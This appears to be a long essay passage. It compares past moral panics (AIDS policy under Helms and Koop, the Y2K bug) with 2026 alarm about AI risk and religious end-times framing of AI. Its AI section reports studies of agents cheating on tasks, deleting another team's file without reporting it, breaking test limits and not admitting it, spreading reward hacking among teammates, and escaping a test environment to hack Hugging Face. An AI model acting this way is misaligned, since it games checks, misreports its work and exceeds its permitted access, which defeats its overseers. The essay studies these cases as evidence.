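People remember Helms for remarks about sodomy and perversion rather than God's judgment, so calling this a religious law would be too simple. But it followed the same reasoning, that the government's job was to discourage the conduct. Religious groups disagreed with one another. According to Christianity Today's *Responding to the AIDS Crisis* (1987), the National Council of Churches' communications commission supported responsible advertising of ways to prevent AIDS, including condoms, while the U.S. Catholic Conference called condom advertisements a "false solution to a serious moral problem".

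Education Week (1988) reported complaints from state and local health officials that the amendment interfered with effective education. An editorial in the Los Angeles Times (1988) argued that Helms's wording did not distinguish promoting something from teaching people about its risks, and that this had already crippled efforts to reach the people in most danger. By the amendment's logic, it wrote, "fire-safety films create pyromaniacs". These complaints came from the law's opponents and do not establish how many infections it caused, but they are credible because gay men were the group at highest risk and the amendment restricted the material written for them.

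In July 1988 the Senate partly relented, voting 61 to 37 for an amendment that would let health authorities and private groups use federal money for materials designed to reduce exposure to the virus, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988). The new wording still banned the promotion of sexual activity, but it now treated heterosexual and homosexual activity alike and required accurate information. ThinkProgress dates the end of Helms's measure to 1992, when a federal court overturned it.

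### Twenty-two years at the border

Helms also sponsored an amendment telling the president to add AIDS to the list of diseases that barred immigrants, and the Senate approved it 96–0 on 2 June 1987 (Voteview, *100th Congress > Senate > Vote 142*). According to the history in the CDC's *Medical Examination of Aliens* (2009), the health department had proposed the same thing in April 1986. At the time, the department was treating AIDS as one more dangerous contagious disease. In July 1987 Congress added HIV infection itself, which excluded people who carried the virus but were not ill.

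Talk of punishment may explain little about how the HIV entry ban began but more about why it lasted, though the evidence is indirect. In January 1991 the health department proposed removing every disease except infectious tuberculosis from the list of those that barred entry. After reading the public comments it kept them all, and in 1993 Congress wrote the HIV ban into the immigration statute. Congress removed that wording in 2008. The ban ended on 4 January 2010, almost six years after the United Nations AIDS programme and the International Organization for Migration had concluded that such restrictions had no public health justification.

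People who wrote to the CDC in 2009 described the harm the ban had done. It had kept out researchers and advocates who had HIV, and nobody had held an international AIDS conference in the United States since 1990. Some immigrants stopped taking their medicine to hide their infection from officials, which raised the amount of virus in their blood and made them more likely to pass it on. About 19,500 of some 20,100 comments supported ending the ban. Many opponents worried about the cost of treatment.

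### An evangelical surgeon general

C. Everett Koop was a children's surgeon, an evangelical Christian and a campaigner against abortion. In one of his films he looked out over a mass of naked dolls representing aborted fetuses and said, "I am standing on the site of Sodom." Liberals in Congress held up his appointment as surgeon general for eight months in 1981, according to Time's *The Missionary Doctor*. According to the historian Jennifer Brier's *Infectious Ideas* (2009), senior officials later thought his beliefs made him the perfect author for a report on AIDS, and they expected him to recommend marriage rather than condoms.

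For the report, Koop consulted groups ranging from the U.S. Catholic Conference to the National Coalition of Black Lesbians and Gays. He feared that Reagan's advisers would remove the advice on condoms, so he gave them numbered copies and collected these at the end of the meeting, saying he wanted to prevent leaks. He published the report on 22 October 1986. It recommended abstinence or faithful monogamy first and condoms for everyone else, called for sex education from an early age, and rejected compulsory testing and quarantine.

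Koop's old allies felt betrayed, and he said he received a "tremendous amount of hate mail" from conservative Christians. Schlafly and another conservative organiser, Paul Weyrich, charged that his proposals represented "the homosexuals' views". Eleven sponsors withdrew from a dinner in his honour, including the presidential contenders Robert Dole and Jack Kemp. Helms did not join the boycott, despite his differences with Koop. At the White House, Reagan's domestic policy adviser Gary Bauer tried to prevent a reprint unless Koop removed the discussion of condoms, but Koop refused. One of Bauer's former aides looked into the groups Koop had consulted and found the safe-sex comics that Helms soon displayed in the Senate.

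Others changed their minds in the opposite direction. The congressman Henry Waxman, a former critic, admitted he had misjudged Koop. Gil Gerald of the National Coalition of Black Lesbians and Gays wrote that the report had "exceeded our expectations". They would surely have been less surprised by the same advice from a liberal doctor.

The best evidence that Koop's faith helped him comes from the Southern Baptists. In an interview with Yancey in *A Surgeon General's Warnings*, Koop recalled describing bathhouse sex to visiting Baptists who "didn't know whether to scream and run, or to cry". He suggested that if they disliked the sex education in schools, they should write their own. Nine months later they invited him to help launch their curriculum, and about twenty of their ministers sent him supportive letters. This is Koop's account, but Christianity Today also reported in 1987 that the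 denomination was preparing AIDS materials. Koop could tell believers that abstinence and monogamy were the best medical protection as well as the moral choice. As a fellow believer, he could also tell them that it angered him when Christians said God was punishing the sick.

With the wider public, Koop's profession mattered more. In 1987 Congress ordered the CDC to send information about AIDS to every household in the country. Davis explains in *Understanding AIDS* that the agency tested four possible sponsors on focus groups. Koop and Reagan received the most positive ratings, but people found Koop more credible on medical questions because he was a physician. Writers also made the text less judgmental, for example by changing "avoid IV drugs" to "avoid sharing needles".

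The pamphlet went out to about 107 million households in May and June 1988. Davis estimates that almost 87 million adults read at least some of it, and in one national survey only 2% of people were offended. Over the summer, the share of Americans who knew that an infected person can look and feel healthy rose from 42% to 47%. The agency could not separate the pamphlet's effect from the effect of the surrounding publicity, and it did not fully assess whether people changed their behavior.

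Koop sometimes brought morality into his speeches on AIDS. Drummond, in *Shifting Blame*, compares his standard AIDS speech with his July 1987 speech to the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People, a civil rights organisation. The standard speech presented the virus as the enemy. Koop spoke more about promiscuity, infidelity and drug use to the mostly Black audience, and added, "I am not apologizing if that sounds like a lesson in morality." Drummond concludes that Koop blamed Black Americans for spreading the disease. The tone did differ, but two speeches are thin evidence for that conclusion. Koop also had a good reason to tell that audience about its risk, since Black Americans made up 12% of the population and 25% of AIDS cases.

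### Was the reaction to AIDS a moral panic?

Critcher names AIDS as one of seven main areas in which scholars have applied the idea of moral panic. Parts of the reaction fit the idea well. Gay men were the folk devil, people worried about catching the disease in restaurants and lavatories, and politicians called for quarantine. But while the country overreacted to patients, the government was doing too little about a growing epidemic, so a single measure of disproportion cannot describe the whole response.

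Simon Watney also objected, in *Policing Desire* (1987), that the term "moral panic" suggests a separate episode that flares up and passes. He thought that newspapers' treatment of gay men with AIDS was the latest stage of a defence of "the family" that had gone on for more than a century, and that calling it a panic mistook a permanent hostility for a temporary loss of judgement. Later polls give him some support. The share of Americans who thought AIDS might be God's punishment did fall to 23%, but that took until 2007, twenty years after his book, which is slow for something that is supposed to be volatile.

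### Two missing digits

The year 2000 problem, or Y2K, had no sinners in it. To save computer memory, which was once very expensive, programmers had stored years as two digits, so that 1935 became 35. Suppose a pension program works out a person's age by subtracting the year of birth from the current year. For someone born in 1935, it gets the right answer in 1999 and a wrong one a year later:

- in 1999, 99 − 35 = 64
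- in 2000, 00 − 35 = −35

The program might reject the negative number and stop, or it might drop the minus sign, record the pensioner's age as 35 and cancel the payments. The second fault was worse in a way, because nobody would notice it until the pensioner complained.

The thorough repair was to store all four digits of the year. A cheaper one, called windowing, made the program read low two-digit numbers as years in the 2000s and high ones as years in the 1900s. With the dividing line, or pivot, at 30, the program reads 00 as 2000 and 35 as 1935, and correctly calculates that they are 65 years apart. But if it sends 40, meaning 1940, to a program whose pivot is 50, the second program will read it as 2040. Some organisations did neither repair and set their clocks back instead.

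Each repair was simple, but programmers had to find every date in millions of lines of old code, fix it and test the result. A common estimate of the cost was a dollar a line. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), the final report of the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, cites a Commerce Department estimate that American government and business spent about $100 billion, including over $8 billion by the federal government. It also cites an estimate of $150 billion to $225 billion for the United States from the research firm Gartner, and worldwide estimates of $320 billion to $500 billion. Some of this money bought new systems that organisations would have needed soon anyway.

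### Preachers, survivalists and senators

The people who forecast collapse from the millennium bug reasoned that essential systems depended on one another. If the power failed, the banks and telephones would fail, and nobody would be able to repair the power. Gary North, a Christian writer who wanted biblical law to govern society, ran a popular website predicting that the fault could not be fixed in time and that modern civilisation would break down. Jerry Falwell, a Baptist preacher who had called AIDS a judgment from God, sold a video guide to the bug and suggested that God might use it to humble the nation and start a religious revival. Michael Hyatt, who worked in Christian publishing, wrote the best seller *The Millennium Bug: How to Survive the Coming Chaos* (1998). Survivalists, many of them not religious, stored food, fuel and water, and used the abbreviation TEOTWAWKI for "the end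 of the world as we know it".

Officials had to scare company directors into paying for repairs without scaring their customers into emptying the banks. They also did not know what would happen. In June 1998 Robert Bennett, the Republican senator who chaired the special committee, said that when people asked him whether the world was going to end, "I say I don't know." FindLaw's *Year 2000 Report* quotes him as expecting anything from a bump in the road to a devastating worldwide recession. In February 1999 the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem (1999) told colleagues that it could not predict the outcome because "the data simply does not exist".

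The committee's first full report came out a week later, and readers interpreted it differently. Internet Scout's *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem* summarised it as a challenge to the worst-case scenarios, with some disruption but no major breakdown of essential services. A columnist in ESJ's *Countdown to Year 2000* (1999) had watched the committee's "almost giddy" leaders say on television that most problems were under control, and was dismayed to read the report. The report warned that emergency planning was only just beginning and that many company boards still thought of Y2K as a matter for technicians. The senators may have believed both messages, but an anxious reader could easily conclude that they were hiding something.

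Officials had more success with practical measures. John Koskinen, who led the president's Y2K council, advised households to prepare as they would for a long holiday weekend, which gave worried people something modest to do. Congress limited the liability of companies that shared information about their repairs in good faith, and later discouraged frivolous lawsuits. The committee held 35 hearings and wrote hundreds of letters to companies and agencies, which helped get senior leaders, and not only computer staff, to deal with the problem. The committee credited Alan Greenspan, chairman of the Federal Reserve, with preventing stockpiling and a flight from American markets.

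The apocalyptic forecasts did not affect these laws, which addressed the fault that engineers had described. Congress did not have to decide whether God had sent it. In the debate over AIDS, by contrast, moral condemnation had been part of the argument about what the government could tell people.

### What failed, and what didn't

Hundreds of problems came to light after midnight. Medicare, the public health insurance scheme for older Americans, paid some bills late, and some credit card companies charged customers twice. Several emergency telephone services had trouble, a spy satellite system lost some of its capacity, and the Hong Kong Futures Exchange had an outage. The Senate committee found that none of the faults had caused serious disruption. It added that nobody would ever know the full extent of the problems, because companies and governments had no reason to advertise their failures.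 On an official international website, 32 countries reported no incidents, although reliable news services had reported many in those countries.

Some faults were slow to appear. A hospital program in Sheffield, England, made the same subtraction as in the pension example, so it miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and underestimated their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. More than 150 women had received wrong results by the time staff found the error in May 2000.

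The New Year may have been quiet because the repairs worked, or because the danger had never been as great as people said. The committee believed the first explanation and thought the money well spent, but its report contains strong evidence for the second. In late 1998 and early 1999, experts expected 2% to 3% of embedded chips, the small processors inside machinery, to fail. After tests late in 1999, they expected 0.001% to fail. For a million chips, that is 10 failures instead of 20,000 to 30,000. Fear of these chips had made the predictions about power stations and water supplies plausible.

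Countries that spent little provide a better test. Most analysts agreed that Italy, Spain and Russia had spent less per person than the United States, and the committee had expected more trouble abroad than at home. The senators admitted it was "somewhat surprising" that so little went wrong. They gave several reasons. Those countries depended less on computers, and because they started late, they could use tools and lessons that others had paid for. They also did more repairs in the last two months of 1999 than anyone had realised. Multinational companies fixed their own foreign sites, and staff stood by to run equipment by hand.

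All of these are plausible, but the senators thought of them after their forecast had failed, and they had an interest in defending the expense. The foreign results seem to rule out an apocalypse. If neglected computers had been able to bring down a modern economy, at least one of the countries that neglected them should have suffered serious disruption in January. But the results do not show that the repairs were unnecessary. In any country, unrepaired programs that subtracted two-digit years would have gone on producing wrong bills and wrong ages. Most likely, the repairs prevented many expensive, mostly local failures, and a cheaper effort would have prevented most of them.

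Whether officials were wrong to spend so much is a separate question, because they had to decide in 1998, when the estimate for chips was still 2% to 3%.

### Success that looks like a false alarm

If people act on a warning and the disaster doesn't happen, they remember the expense but see no benefit. Many now call this the prevention paradox. The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose had used the term differently, to describe a measure that greatly benefits a population but offers little to each person in it.

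When people have taken precautions, a quiet outcome is weak evidence that the danger was never serious. Suppose, using invented numbers, that in 1999 you thought there was a 50% chance that Y2K was a serious danger. If it was serious and your country had done its repairs, the chance of a quiet New Year was perhaps 95%. If it was never serious, the chance was 99%. Because a quiet New Year is almost equally likely either way, it should lower your estimate only from 50% to about 49%.

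In a country that made no repairs, the chance of a quiet New Year was perhaps 20% if the danger was serious, so a quiet result should lower your estimate that it was serious to about 17%. This is why Italy is more informative than the United States. But if borrowed tools, late repairs and simpler systems raised that 20% to 60%, your estimate should fall only to about 38%. The dispute over Y2K is largely about how likely a quiet New Year was in such a country if the danger was serious.

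Anyone whose forecast fails can also use the paradox to claim that the warning worked. Koop's report projected 270,000 American AIDS cases by the end of 1991, and doctors reported 206,000. The National Library of Medicine calls the difference a measure of his education campaign's effectiveness. That is doubtful because untreated HIV usually takes about ten years to cause AIDS, so most people who fell ill by 1991 had caught the virus before Koop published the report. Education may have prevented many infections, but most of the resulting reduction in AIDS cases would have come after 1991.

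Britain had the same argument about its government's 1986 AIDS campaign, which used apocalyptic imagery without the religion. In the television advertisement, a volcano erupted, a chisel carved the word "AIDS" into a tombstone, and the actor John Hurt warned of a deadly disease with no known cure. Twenty-five years later, a journalist credited the campaign with saving Britain from an epidemic on the scale of Africa's. spiked's *AIDS and the rise of the behaviour police* (2011) replied that few people in Britain had the virus and that the way it spread had always made such an epidemic unlikely.

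## Is the alarm about AI a moral panic?

The Y2K forecasts were tied to a date, so by the spring of 2000 anyone could compare them with events. Warnings about catastrophic AI risk (the risk that advanced AI causes mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control) have no such date. People who think these warnings are exaggerated therefore rely heavily on arguing that this alarm resembles earlier ones that came to nothing.

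Several writers described the alarm about AI as a panic in September 2026. Early that month Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from the AI company Anthropic after four months because he thought the technology threatened human existence. Bode (2026), in *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, argued that the press's obsession with doomsday misdirected attention from a deadlier problem, the failure of the agencies that regulate companies. Lind (2026) compared the alarm to the reaction to Covid in the title *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic*. The resignation was an unusual triggering event because it was a warning rather than a harm.

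### The case that it is a panic

The comparison with earlier technologies dates from the months after ChatGPT's release. In *Tech Panics, Generative AI, and the Need for Regulatory Caution*, Grady and Castro (2023) describe a cycle with four stages. First, few people know the new tool. Second, campaigners raise fears about it, journalists compete to report the worst of them, and politicians repeat them. Third, the fears fade as the public starts using the tool. Fourth, the campaigners move on to something newer. Grady and Castro say that novels, recorded music and films all went through this cycle. In 1927 a physician in Heidelberg blamed jazz for tooth decay. In 1916 the British home secretary, Herbert Samuel, attributed much of the rise in juvenile delinquency to films, but in 1932 he told Parliament that without the cinema there would probably be more crime.

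Grady and Castro placed AI in the second stage and asked governments to hold off on laws aimed at it. They had good examples of exaggeration. *Vice*, for instance, announced in a headline that AI would affect 80% of American workers' jobs, when the researchers had said that 80% of workers could see at least a tenth of their tasks affected.

Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley (2024), in *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*, list signs of a technology panic in print: apocalyptic language, references to films such as *The Terminator*, demands for sweeping controls, and disregard for the costs of those controls. Their leading example is Eliezer Yudkowsky, a cofounder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who wrote in *Time* in 2023 that governments should be willing to "destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". Weiss-Blatt and her coauthors accept that algorithms can do real harm, but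 object that the most extreme claims crowd out discussion of everything else.

Most of these signs, like Goode's dramatic words, would also appear in a true warning. Ignoring the harm a proposed response could do is a better sign of panic, but Yudkowsky acknowledged that harm when he wrote that nuclear powers should accept some risk of nuclear war to stop the largest training runs.

James Lewis is blunter in *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, written for the Washington think tank CSIS. He calls the threat "nonsense with no basis in fact" and lists earlier predictions that failed, including global famine, overpopulation and the exhaustion of oil. He also includes a commentator's 2019 prediction that the next pandemic would kill tens of millions of people, and replies that Covid killed 7 million, but that figure counts only confirmed deaths. The World Health Organization estimated almost 15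 million excess deaths for 2020 and 2021 alone, so the forecast was much closer than Lewis allows. He exempts nuclear weapons, which he considers the only technology ever to have threatened humanity's existence, so even on his account at least one such alarm was about a real danger.

Luccioni and LaCroix (2026) make the newest and most developed version of the argument in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?*. They think the panic about AI reverses Cohen's model, in which respectable society condemns a weak and marginal group. In the case of AI, the executives and chief scientists of the leading companies give the warnings, and the folk devil is an imaginary, superhuman version of their own product. A company that says its technology could destroy civilisation is also telling investors how powerful it is. Borrowing from Hall and colleagues' study of mugging, Luccioni and LaCroix argue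 that talk of rogue machines diverts public anger from electricity use, surveillance and the taking of artists' work, and makes these conflicts look like engineering problems that only the companies' experts can solve. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, and Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, make similar complaints.

Luccioni and LaCroix persuasively point out that "AI" refers to chatbots, hiring software, weather models and machines that do not exist, and that protesting against all of them at once encourages people to imagine a single being with a will of its own. But they then write about "the moral panic about AI" as though it were one thing too. Their claim about distraction also fits poorly with their own evidence. They report that opposition to data centres became one of the most bipartisan issues of the 2026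 American midterm elections, in a year when extinction was often in the headlines, so fear of rogue machines did not keep electricity and water out of politics. A warning may also be true even if a company profits from it.

### The case that it is not

Many of the warnings come from the field's leading scientists. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose research underlies today's systems. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in *AI going rogue?*, concede that such names give the warnings considerable legitimacy. But when they read 81 peer-reviewed papers on the subject, they found bold claims with little support, often based on the idea that machines would become conscious. They searched for those papers in September 2024,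 so their review doesn't cover the experiments of the past two years.

Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, answers that working in the industry makes people less reliable judges of it, and that most of their predictions have been wrong. The satanic panic is another reason for caution, since accredited experts vouched for the existence of the cults but never had evidence that an outsider could check.

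The supposed danger from AI is a technical property rather than a secret group of people, so it is easier to check. Developers train a model partly by rewarding high scores on tasks, but a score only approximates what they want. A model can sometimes raise the score without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. The fear is that more capable systems will take such shortcuts where the consequences are grave, and that nobody will be able to stop them. That fear may be wrong, but researchers can test parts of it.

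The security start-up Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* on 1 December 2026. It measures how often AI agents, which are models that carry out multi-step jobs with little supervision, cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was using and finished without reporting it. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. At the other extreme, Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

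The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, had already found cheating in every model it checked for cheating. It told the models to break into a computer system within set limits and counted any step outside those limits as cheating. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives rates between 9.1% and 14.1% for four of the models, over 475 runs each. When AISI asked the models afterwards, they did not consistently admit what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Some models may have misunderstood the rules.

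Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied what happens when agents work together. Vaid gave them programming problems with one faulty test, which correct code would fail. The instructions forbade writing code just to fool the test, and an honest agent could report the fault. The main results were:

- **Alone.** 7% of agents cheated.
- **In teams.** 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen any teammate's work. Vaid traced the increase to one sentence in the instructions, which stated that code passing the visible tests is accepted.
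- **After an accepted cheat.** 94% of agents cheated if the team's record showed a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% if it showed only honest work.
- **After a rejected cheat.** An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them cheated anyway.

These experiments are limited because Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them and every task was a programming problem with a single faulty test. In networks of 256 agents, cheating spread from neighbour to neighbour on the first problem, but all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second. Results also depend on the model and the test. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in Vaid's experiments and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat, but it cheated in 4.1% of Gray Swan's runs.

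The studies show that current models break explicit rules to get a better score. The rates vary widely, which suggests that developers can do a lot to reduce the cheating. According to The Decoder, the institute concluded that cheating depends substantially on how a company trains a model "and not just raw capability". The evidence linking small cheats to catastrophe is weaker. Cawley (2026) quotes the argument for this link in the headline, *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, and InternetUA mentions Anthropic research from August in which models that had learned to cheat in training went on to misbehave more seriously. Nobody has shown that such behaviour would extend to trying to take control from people.

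### What is still speculative?

Sceptics often call advanced AI speculative, and some of what they said about its limits is now out of date. Grady and Castro wrote in 2023 that ChatGPT had not learned the rules of chemistry and was only parroting what people had written. The columnist Jason Riley cites the economist Daron Acemoglu, who doubts that AI is close to rivalling human creativity. In November 2026 AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that mathematicians had been trying to prove since 1859, so it had no existing proof to parrot. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, noted that a proof made with Anthropic's Claude had appeared that month, written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

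Computer security has changed as quickly. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a simulated company network that had no deliberate weaknesses and whose design had passed a security review. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra completed the attack in all 12 attempts, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The institute had switched off the safeguards used in the public version, so the result doesn't show what an ordinary customer could get the model to do.

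In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents escaped a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and data, while looking for the answers to a security evaluation. Luccioni and LaCroix complain that people treated a corporate security failure as the unpredictable conduct of a machine. OpenAI was responsible, as they say, but the agents also went beyond their limits in pursuit of a score, as people warning about AI had said such systems would.

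Luccioni and LaCroix's broader claim, that superintelligence does not exist and may never exist, is still reasonable. So is Bareis and colleagues' view that nobody can prove or disprove a forecast of machines taking over. In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, Pinker (2026) separates AI safety from AI doom, and the evidence from 2026 bears more directly on safety. Some models are now known to be highly capable and prone to breaking rules. It remains speculative that a future system would gain lasting power over people, resist every attempt to correct it and cause mass death.

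### Five criteria and several fears

"Alarm about AI" also includes fears about jobs, children, chatbot companions and data centres, and Goode and Ben-Yehuda's criteria give different answers for each.

All these fears meet the criterion of concern. In March 2023, more than 25,000 people signed a letter asking laboratories to pause training the most powerful systems for six months. Economists, including some who believe in free markets, have signed a letter calling for immediate action to protect workers. American states have restricted AI companions and therapy tools. Polls find that most Americans oppose building more data centres, and San Francisco, New York State and Thailand have temporarily halted construction. Campaigners may be adding to the worry. *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, a letter from the education company DeepLearning.AI, accuses some organisations of surveying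 the public to find whatever message will turn people against the technology.

Hostility is harder to find in the debate over extinction. A future machine makes a poor folk devil because nobody can arrest or shun it. Company executives attract anger, but they are rich and powerful, and Critcher doubts that such people can remain folk devils for long. Hostility to buildings is more obvious. Activists threw acid-filled balloons at a data centre site in Amsterdam. Others vandalised Mila, a Montreal research institute founded by Bengio, one of the best-known people warning about AI, and left the words "BURN THE DATA CENTERS".

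People suspected of using AI may be the nearest equivalent to Cohen's Mods and Rockers. Luccioni and LaCroix describe amateur detectives who search books for signs of machine writing, and authors who have lost contracts, prizes or jobs over accusations of using AI. The accusations have fallen disproportionately on Black and other nonwhite writers, and early studies found that detection software was biased against people writing in a second language. The accused have little power to defend themselves, and the evidence against them is often unreliable.

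Consensus is weakest on the risk of extinction. Scientists, executives and columnists contradict one another in public every week, in contrast to the united front that Cohen found in 1964. Economists also disagree about AI's effect on jobs. Opposition to data centres comes closest to consensus, because it crosses party lines.

The evidence on volatility is mixed. Fear of extinction rose suddenly in the spring of 2023 and again in September 2026, but it has not gone away. Grady and Castro cite a 2000 *Wired* article, "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us". They expected fear to fade once people used the new tools, but more than three years later it had not. This doesn't refute their cycle, because they set no time limit, and their history of the panic over books runs from the fifteenth century to the twentieth. But it does make the cycle a poor guide to when, or whether, a particular fear will fade.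 Fear for jobs keeps returning. Mani Basharzad, writing for the Foundation for Economic Education, notes that the economist David Ricardo worried about machinery during the Industrial Revolution.

That leaves disproportion, which matters most. It is easiest to judge for data centres, because people can measure electricity, water and pollution. City Journal treats opposition to them as part of a "techlash" that also includes resistance to driverless cars, but residents who object to gas turbines next door have a real problem to object to. Some of the figures in circulation are still doubtful. Luccioni and LaCroix repeat an estimate that replacing Google's 13.7 billion daily searches with AI agents would take 200 gigawatts, almost half the average load on the American grid. That is about 350 watt-hours per search, roughly 1,500 times Google's 2025 figure of 0.24 watt-hours for its median AI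 text prompt. An agent does far more work than a chatbot answering one prompt, but a difference that large needs justification.

The alarm about jobs is so far much greater than the harm. American employers cited AI for more than 100,000 job cuts in 2026, in an economy with about 160 million workers, and some may have blamed AI to avoid admitting other problems. Lewis expects automation to create more jobs than it destroys, as it has in the past. Basharzad would do nothing until there is clear evidence of widespread harm, but that policy would be hard on the people who lose their jobs first. Grady and Castro say that musicians' fears of recorded sound were unfounded, but most musicians who played for silent films lost that work when the talkies arrived.

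Fears about children and AI companions most resemble past technology panics, with adults again arguing about what a new medium does to the young. The Fulcrum argues that disgust and unease are driving the new state laws, and Luccioni and LaCroix cite research finding that early fears about companions were often exaggerated. Families have also sued OpenAI over deaths, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged delusions and suicide. Courts have not yet decided most of these claims. As with social media, the average effect could be small even if a few users are seriously harmed.

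There is no count of victims to compare with the alarm about catastrophic AI risk, so whether the alarm is a moral panic depends on how probable the catastrophe is. The record of past false alarms is relevant to estimating that probability.

### Can past false alarms settle it?

In a lesson headed "This Time Is Not Different", Grady and Castro reason that past scares about technology were false, so this one is too. That record is relevant, but only as a starting estimate, which specific evidence should then change.

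Suppose there have been 1,000 alarms of this kind and 50 of them, or 5%, proved right. Suppose also that evidence as specific as the cheating studies turns up in 80% of the alarms that are right and 8% of those that are false, so it is ten times likelier when an alarm is right. Then:

- right alarms with such evidence: 80% of 50 = 40
- false alarms with such evidence: 8% of 950 = 76
- probability that an alarm with such evidence is right: 40 ÷ (40 + 76) = 34%

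At 34%, the alarm is still more likely to be false than true, because the estimate started from the past record. Someone who ignored the record and started at 50% would have ended at 91%. But 34% is nearly seven times the starting figure based on the record, and a danger that probable can't be dismissed as nonsense.

Both inputs are open to dispute, and the answer changes greatly with them:

| Share of such alarms that prove right | Evidence 2 times likelier if right | 10 times likelier | 50 times likelier |
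|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 9% | 34% |
| 5% | 10% | 34% | 72% |
| 20% | 33% | 71% | 93% |

The first input depends on which alarms count as similar. Grady and Castro chose novels, records and films, all media that provoked fears that now look silly. A list that included asbestos, leaded petrol and the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer would give a much higher share. A list of predicted human extinctions could only give zero, because nobody would be left to record a prediction that came true. It could still include near misses, and there have been several involving nuclear weapons. Grady and Castro also concede that some dangers never arrived because society and markets adapted to reduce them. By that account, some of the "false" alarms were useful warnings, as many of the Y2K warnings were.

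People disagree even more about the second input. A sceptic can say that software trained to maximise a score will obviously exploit loopholes, whether or not it could ever threaten humanity. On that view, the cheating studies are almost as likely if the alarm is false as if it is true, so the correct column is the first one, or something lower still. Someone more worried would answer that models have broken explicit rules, failed to admit it and escaped from a test, and that each of these was predicted before it was observed. Multiplying by ten again for each new study would be a mistake, though, because the studies mostly measure the same tendency. Falling rates of cheating in the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic should also count, as evidence against the alarm.

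Whether the alarm is "right" also depends on which harm is meant. Evidence that makes serious accidents with AI agents more probable may raise the probability of extinction much less, so the 34% in the example is not the probability that AI will kill everyone.

A low probability does not make the alarm a moral panic either, because whether alarm is disproportionate depends on the size of the harm as well as its likelihood. Even a 2% chance of human extinction would justify spending a great deal on testing and security. Yudkowsky's proposed airstrikes are harder to defend at that probability, because they could themselves start a nuclear war.

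## Who describes AI in religious or conspiratorial terms, and what do they want?

Many people who are alarmed about AI do not talk about probabilities, and some describe it in religious terms. In a recent Sunday sermon at Gospel Light Baptist Church in Orangeburg, South Carolina, the pastor Joseph Hutchinson turned to the Book of Revelation and told his congregation of about 150 that "AI wants to be God". Higgins (2026) reports in the Wall Street Journal article *AI Has a God Problem* that Hutchinson chose the subject because members kept asking about it. In roughly fifty years of preaching, he had not heard so much anxiety about anything else, including wars and the economy.

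Hutchinson's sermon is an example of religious framing, which presents a danger as demonic, a divine judgment or a sign of the end times. It often mixes with conspiratorial framing, which presents a danger, or a warning about it, as the secret plan of a powerful group. Among speakers who use this language about AI, Hutchinson and many other preachers see evil in AI itself, while the investor Peter Thiel sees it in the attempt to control AI. Pope Leo XIV and several Protestant bodies make religious arguments about AI without predicting the end of the world.

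### The beast and its mark

The imagery comes from the Bible. The first letter of John warns of an "antichrist" and adds that many have already come. Paul writes of a "man of sin". Revelation describes a beast that rises from the sea, and a mark that people must carry to buy or sell. Many Christians combine these figures into one person, the Antichrist, who will rule the whole world shortly before Christ returns. Armageddon is the final battle. *Voyages to the End of the World*, a 2025 essay by Thiel and Sam Wolfe in the religious journal First Things, lists people who were earlier suspected of being the Antichrist, including Nero, Muhammad, various popes, Peter the Great, Napoleon and Franklin Roosevelt.

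American Pentecostal and evangelical preachers made the end times a familiar subject in the 1970s and 1980s with prophecy sermons and charts of the last days, according to Religion News Service's *Antichrist or Armageddon?* (2025). Some preachers now include AI in their teaching about the end times. The Texas pastor Jimmy Evans, founder of EndTimes.com, said on a Christian talk show that he saw companies starting to sell AI in 2023 as "announcing the arrival of the Antichrist", according to DeSoto in the Western Journal. Brandon Biggs, a YouTuber who says he predicted the attempt on Donald Trump's life in July 2024, now warns of an "AI metamorphosis", according to The Christian Post's *Brandon Biggs warns against ‘AI metamorphosis’* (2026).

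In Harrison House's *Will AI Usher In the Beast System?*, the evangelist Perry Stone begins cautiously, calling language models "still just software" and pointing out that people control the power switch. He then asks readers to imagine what could happen if the models became something more because nobody had set clear boundaries. Apart from the title's biblical reference, this is close to the loss of control that some AI researchers fear.

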